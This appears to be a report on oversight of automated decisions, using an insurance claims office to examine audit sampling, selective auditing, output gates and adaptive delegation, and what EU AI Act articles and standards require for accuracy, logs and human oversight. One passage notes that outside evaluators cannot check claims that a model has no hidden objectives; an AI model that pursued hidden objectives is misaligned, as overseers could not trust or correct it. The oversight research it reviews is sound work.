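| 120 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 7 | 7% | 58% |
| 360 | 10.8 | 21.6 | 17 | 5% | 87% |
| 600 | 18 | 36 | 27 | 3% | 95% |

The office can get 600 labels by checking 10% of the band in one month or by pooling five months of the 2% audit. Pooling costs nothing extra but takes four months longer. A doubled error rate costs $18,000 a month, so noticing it four months later would cost $72,000. Checking 600 claims every month instead of 120 would cost an extra $69,120 a year, before counting the errors that the checks correct. The larger audit is therefore worth paying for if the office expects the error rate to double about once a year.

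These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they caught only half, a true rate of 6% would look like the usual 3%. For some claims, nobody can establish the truth. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar problem in medicine by asking experts to estimate what would have happened, and evaluates those cases separately.

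The audit can also adjust the threshold automatically. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) control the share of the model's errors that nobody reviews. With the top band automated and a 2% audit, that share is about 16% at the claims office. If the office wanted 10%, it could use their simplest method:

1. Review every claim below the threshold and a random 2% of the others.
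2. When a review below the threshold finds an error, lower the threshold slightly.
3. When a random check finds an error, raise the threshold by much more, because that error represents about 50 that nobody checked.

The two adjustments balance when 10% of errors go unreviewed. With a random-check probability γ and a step size η, the average gap from the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors

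If η is 0.01, that is about 13 percentage points after a month and one point after a year. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores or a stable mix of claims, but it assumes reviewers are always right. The method can also be erratic. With these settings, one error found by a random check raises the threshold by 0.44, which would send every claim to reviewers until they had found several hundred errors. A smaller step avoids this but weakens the guarantee in the early months.

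Gibbs and colleagues also develop more efficient versions. In experiments on screening harmful requests to language models, annotating text and labelling data, their methods stayed within the error limit with much less review than the other methods tested.

### Three designs that join the layers

Researchers have also proposed ways to combine several layers in one system. Three designs from 2026 show how much the testing varies.

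| Design | Simulation | Recorded data | Live decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered Accountability Architecture Framework | No | No | No |
| Gate between model and user | No | Yes, with planted faults | No |
| Policy that adjusts the AI's authority | Yes | Yes, with stored AI outputs | No |

The Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, an August 2026 synthesis by Chaturvedi and colleagues, has four levels: the model and its origins, the application built around it, human oversight, and governance with audits and redress. Evidence passes up through the levels and authority passes down. But a deployer has no authority over the company that supplies its model, and the researchers think accountability breaks down most often between the two. They say it would count against the framework if a system satisfied every level but was still unaccountable in a way the framework couldn't diagnose,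 as in a dispute over whether the decision rule itself is fair.

The framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it doesn't fit the claims office's top band, where the lack of labels is worst.

Al Shehri's *Beyond Model-Centric AI* (2026) tests a gate that checks each output before release. The gate scores whether the output has the right form, its records are complete, and the input and the model's confidence look normal. It then releases the output, flags it for extra treatment or blocks it. Al Shehri trained a fraud model on the earliest 227,845 of 284,807 card transactions, tested it on the rest, and planted faults in the test data.

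The gate stopped 99 of 100 heavily distorted inputs but only 2 of 100 mildly distorted ones. It caught 16 of the model's 38 errors. The harm it prevented was worth 4.5 times its cost if releasing an unreliable output counted as harm even when the answer was right, but only about 50% to 70% of its cost if only wrong answers counted.

When Al Shehri also ran the same checks after release, they detected the same 104 problems but prevented none, while the gate cut the cost of released errors by 82%. This is largely because the setup gave later checks no way to undo a decision. An insurer can often reopen a refusal, so later checks would be more useful in insurance.

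The third design adjusts how much weight an AI's recommendation gets. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, applies it to investment, using the formula

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established method's recommendation

If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund in shares, the established method recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts in 50%. The policy lowers α when its estimate of market conditions is uncertain, has just changed sharply or implies large losses. The AI's stated confidence alone does not change α.

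In simulations of an AI that became unreliable, following the AI fully lost 2.5% a year, while the policy gained 5.6%. The established method alone gained 5.3%, so most of the benefit came from having that method as a fallback. With a perfect AI, the policy gained 6.1% a year, while following the AI fully gained 8.9%.

Dixon compared the policy with five simpler rules and found it had the best governance score in three of four situations. The policy has an advantage on that score because it optimises the same objective. The policy tied with a simple confidence threshold on average rank for risk-adjusted returns.

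In a replay of historical markets, the policy worked as intended, raising α from 0.26 to 0.76 as Dixon improved the AI's evidence. But the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon presents the replay as a test of whether authority follows the quality of the evidence, not as a test of investment performance.

Investment also avoids most of the selective labels problem, because market prices show how a recommendation would have done even if nobody followed it, while the claims office has no equivalent source of labels.

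### The case against more layers

Extra layers cost money, slow decisions and can themselves fail. Al Shehri's gate typically took about 4 milliseconds when requests arrived one at a time. With 64 at once, the slowest 1% took at least 838 milliseconds. When he made the gate fail on 1% of requests, letting those requests through released 575 unchecked outputs, while blocking them stopped 574 correct ones. The gate also performed badly on the full data when it used settings fitted to an earlier sample of 20,000 transactions, catching only 40% of the heavily distorted inputs.

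Human review has similar limits. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that relying heavily on experts scales poorly and that researchers still haven't settled which cases people should review first.

Layers can also give false assurance. If the top band's error rate doubled, the claims office could still have complete records, stable scores and careful reviewers in the other bands. All its reports would look good unless someone checked the automated claims.

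Supporters reply that each layer exposes failures that the others miss. The direct way to test this is to remove one layer and measure what happens. Al Shehri ran this kind of test on the individual checks inside his gate.

| Check removed | Heavily distorted inputs stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Form of the output | 99% |
| Completeness of records | 99% |
| Input values within the usual range | 93% |
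| Model's confidence | 62% |
| Anomaly detector | 1% |

Three of the five checks therefore caught inputs that the rest of the gate would have missed. The record check added nothing because the planted gaps in the records were unrelated to the model's errors. In a real system, missing records might indicate a malfunction. This measure also doesn't count the value of records in later investigations.

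The experiment also shows that a badly chosen measure can create false assurance. Removing the anomaly detector raised the gate's benefit-to-cost ratio from 58 to 480, because the gate then blocked almost nothing and its costs were close to zero. A manager who looked only at that ratio would remove the detector, even though it was the most useful check.

Removing a check inside one gate is different from removing a whole layer. The earlier experiment with the licensed firm came closer to removing a layer and found that record-keeping had no effect on outcomes, but its agents worked in a test setting. No published study appears to have removed one of the four layers from a live system and counted the extra errors.

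The size of such a study may be one reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new layer cut the top band's error rate from 3% to 2%, the claims office would need about 3,800 labelled claims with the layer and 3,800 without it, which would cost about $91,000 in total. The layer would save $6,000 a month, so recovering the cost of the study alone would take about 15 months.

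## What laws and standards require

Legislators have already made parts of the four layers compulsory. The most detailed rules are in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties concern high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (Annex III).

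Most of these duties don't apply yet. Annex III systems originally had to comply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. Some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still gives the old date.

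Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until the provider significantly changes their design. The exemption covers every copy of the same model. A lender could therefore buy an old credit-scoring system in 2029 without the new duties applying, as long as the provider sold at least one copy before the duties began and has not significantly changed the design since.

The claims office would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. For insurance, Annex III lists only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not decisions on car or water damage claims. But the rules would cover a lender that used the same combination of model, threshold and reviewers, so the office is still a useful test of what the articles require.

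### Confidence and accuracy

Articles 12, 13, 14, 15, 19 and 26 are the most relevant to the layers. They require accuracy, but they don't require a system to state its confidence or any confidence it does state to be calibrated.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy that stays consistent throughout the system's life. It sets no minimum, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. *Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people.

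The claims model's provider could declare an accuracy of 88.8% without reporting the accuracy in the middle band, where outputs scored 0.90 are correct 82% of the time. A customer's lawyer might object that Article 13 also requires, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output, and that nobody can interpret a score of 0.90 correctly without the 82% figure. This reading seems reasonable, but the wording is general, and the provider could reply that it offers the score as a ranking, not a probability.

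More specific wording that suits every system would be hard to write. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a think tank's analysis of Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act, points out that the Act covers so many techniques and uses that criteria general enough for all of them may not be useful for any. It proposes setting some elements centrally, such as the main categories of information that providers must supply.

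In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to report measures of uncertainty with their performance tests. These measures, such as the range of 96% to 98% in the audit of the office's top band, show how reliable a test result is. An organisation could report such a range for its system's overall accuracy without ever checking whether the system's confidence scores are calibrated.

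### Logs and how long to keep them

The clearest legal duty is to record events. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider and the deployer monitor the system.

The article specifies minimum contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, those logs must cover:

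- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 states the purposes of the log but doesn't list its contents, so a lender can't tell whether to store the confidence score, the threshold or the model version. The article also doesn't mention hash chains or any other form of tamper evidence.

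Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

If these rules applied to the claims office, it would still have to hold the log of the March refusal when the customer complained in June. If she had complained in October, an office that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could already have deleted it. She could argue that six months isn't an appropriate period for insurance claims, but that wouldn't recover the log.

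ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 on how organisations manage AI, includes a control on event logging, which should be running at least while the system is in use. The standard is voluntary. Organisations can be certified as following it, but the certificate covers how they manage AI and is not evidence that a particular log is complete.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 12. In *AI*, an article for the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Mushahwar (2026) argues that regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission expect companies to answer for what their AI does, and that in practice companies must therefore be able to reconstruct decisions. She cites no statute that requires this, so a company that accepts her argument would be keeping records to defend itself later.

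### Human oversight without a deferral rule

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* is mainly about design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
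- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that deployers must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article specifies which cases a person must see or requires a person to read every decision. They also don't set a confidence threshold or require one. If the rules covered the claims office, it could probably keep automating its whole top band, as long as someone monitored the system and could step in.

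The one fixed rule is that nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule depends on what the system is for, so a match with a score of 0.99 needs as many confirmations as one with a score of 0.60.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives the customer another route to a human decision. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone because a contract requires it, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. This could apply to a refused insurance claim. The customer can use this right even when the model is confidently wrong, but only if they know enough to ask.

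The requirement on automation bias is unusual because it makes a psychological finding part of the law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether making people aware of the bias is enough. The duty falls mainly on providers, but much of the bias comes from the work setting, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. Their doubt fits the evidence that training doesn't reliably protect physicians from faulty suggestions.

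Seth and Sankarapu similarly complain that the Act requires providers to enable correct interpretation but doesn't define how faithful an explanation must be or how anyone should check it. A provider could technically comply by supplying a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model, even if the map was misleading.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found the same vagueness in research proposals for human oversight, which often don't say who reviews, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule the system. They think someone should be accountable for choosing a threshold, and want organisations to record the reasons for the choice. None of the six articles calls for such a record.

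### The unfinished standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards that are supposed to fill in these details. The ones most relevant to the layers are still drafts. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

| Draft | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
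| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation draft, May 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, international standard | Final draft by June 2026, publication listed for June 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, September 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Consultation draft, May 2026 |

The two logging drafts are meant to work together. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) defines common logging capabilities and a model of the information to record. Its European counterpart is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European programme builds on technical foundations from the international one. If the international standard is published as planned in mid-June 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to adapt their logs to it.

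The draft standard on human oversight applies to every sector and is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to the German standards body DIN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A standard that broad may give little guidance on how many claims a reviewer can read in an hour, although this strongly affects whether the review works.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft standard can skip the formal vote if the response to its consultation is positive. Comments from the consultation then go into the standard's next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. Providers get a standard sooner, but the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

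Official guidance fills some of the gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, helped produce 16 practical guides, including a *Human oversight guideline*, as recommendations for companies to use until the standards are ready. The European Commission was going to require providers to use a template for their post-sale monitoring plans, but under the Omnibus it will publish a voluntary one by September 2, 2027.

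### Who has to let outsiders check

The EU AI Act mostly relies on providers to check their own compliance. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can require an assessment by an outside body before sale. A company selling a credit-scoring model does its own assessment, so the assessor is not independent. Public authorities can investigate later. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises that system, and can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

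The US Federal Reserve's guidance on effective challenge is unenforceable and written for banks, so it wouldn't oblige the claims office to do anything.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to undergo an independent audit every year. According to Seth and Sankarapu, California's SB 1047 would have required outside parties to judge whether a model was safe, but the law that replaced it, SB 53, requires disclosure and prompt incident reports instead.

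California returned to the subject in September 2026, when SB 813 and AB 1405 became law. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to designate private organisations that could certify AI models. AB 1405 began as a proposal to make AI auditors register with the state and to restrict their ties to the companies they audit. Such rules can make auditors more independent, but auditors still need enough access to find problems.

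Unlike all these duties, the White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its terms resemble the Illinois audit, but a company that dropped its auditor would not be breaking a statutory duty to have one.

The claims office would learn little about its own scores even from the Illinois audit. An auditor could spend months examining the company that trained the model without learning that the model gets 64% of the office's middle-band water damage claims right.

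### Duties compared with methods

Engineers can already do the logging the law requires, and much more, at little cost. They can also declare a system's accuracy if someone has labelled a representative sample of cases.

Consistent accuracy, which Article 15 requires, is harder to prove because the provider is responsible for it but the deployer has the cases. Cases in the office's top confidence band have labels only if the office pays for random checks. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the instructions and inform the provider "where relevant", but this may not produce any labels from that band.

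Nobody has an easy way to show that human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are simple but may not show whether the oversight works, with experiments on human overseers, which take more resources and have to fit the setting. An experiment at the claims office could need about 1,800 seeded test cases. A checklist would only confirm that the office had appointed reviewers, trained them and given them an override button.

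Some duties require more than any outside evaluator can now verify. Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that seven laws and frameworks seem to assume with the access that independent evaluators usually get. For each of the seven, evaluators were unable to check at least one kind of claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to being fully checkable, because it breaks many of its principles down into specific tests. The gap was widest for claims that a model has no hidden objectives.

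The opposite mismatch is more common for the claims office: none of the six articles specifically requires it to audit its calibration, check a random sample of its automated claims, or have an outside party sign its latest hash every night. Article 15 requires providers to address feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after release. If careless reviewers make the model look better than it is and the office lowers its threshold as a result, that duty may not apply, because the model itself hasn't learned anything.

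A law that only required calibrated confidence would be a poor remedy, because the provider could comply by giving every claim the same score of 0.888, which would be useless for routing. A limit on the error rate among automated decisions, measured on a random sample, would be harder to satisfy with an uninformative score. It would also apply to systems that produce no confidence score.
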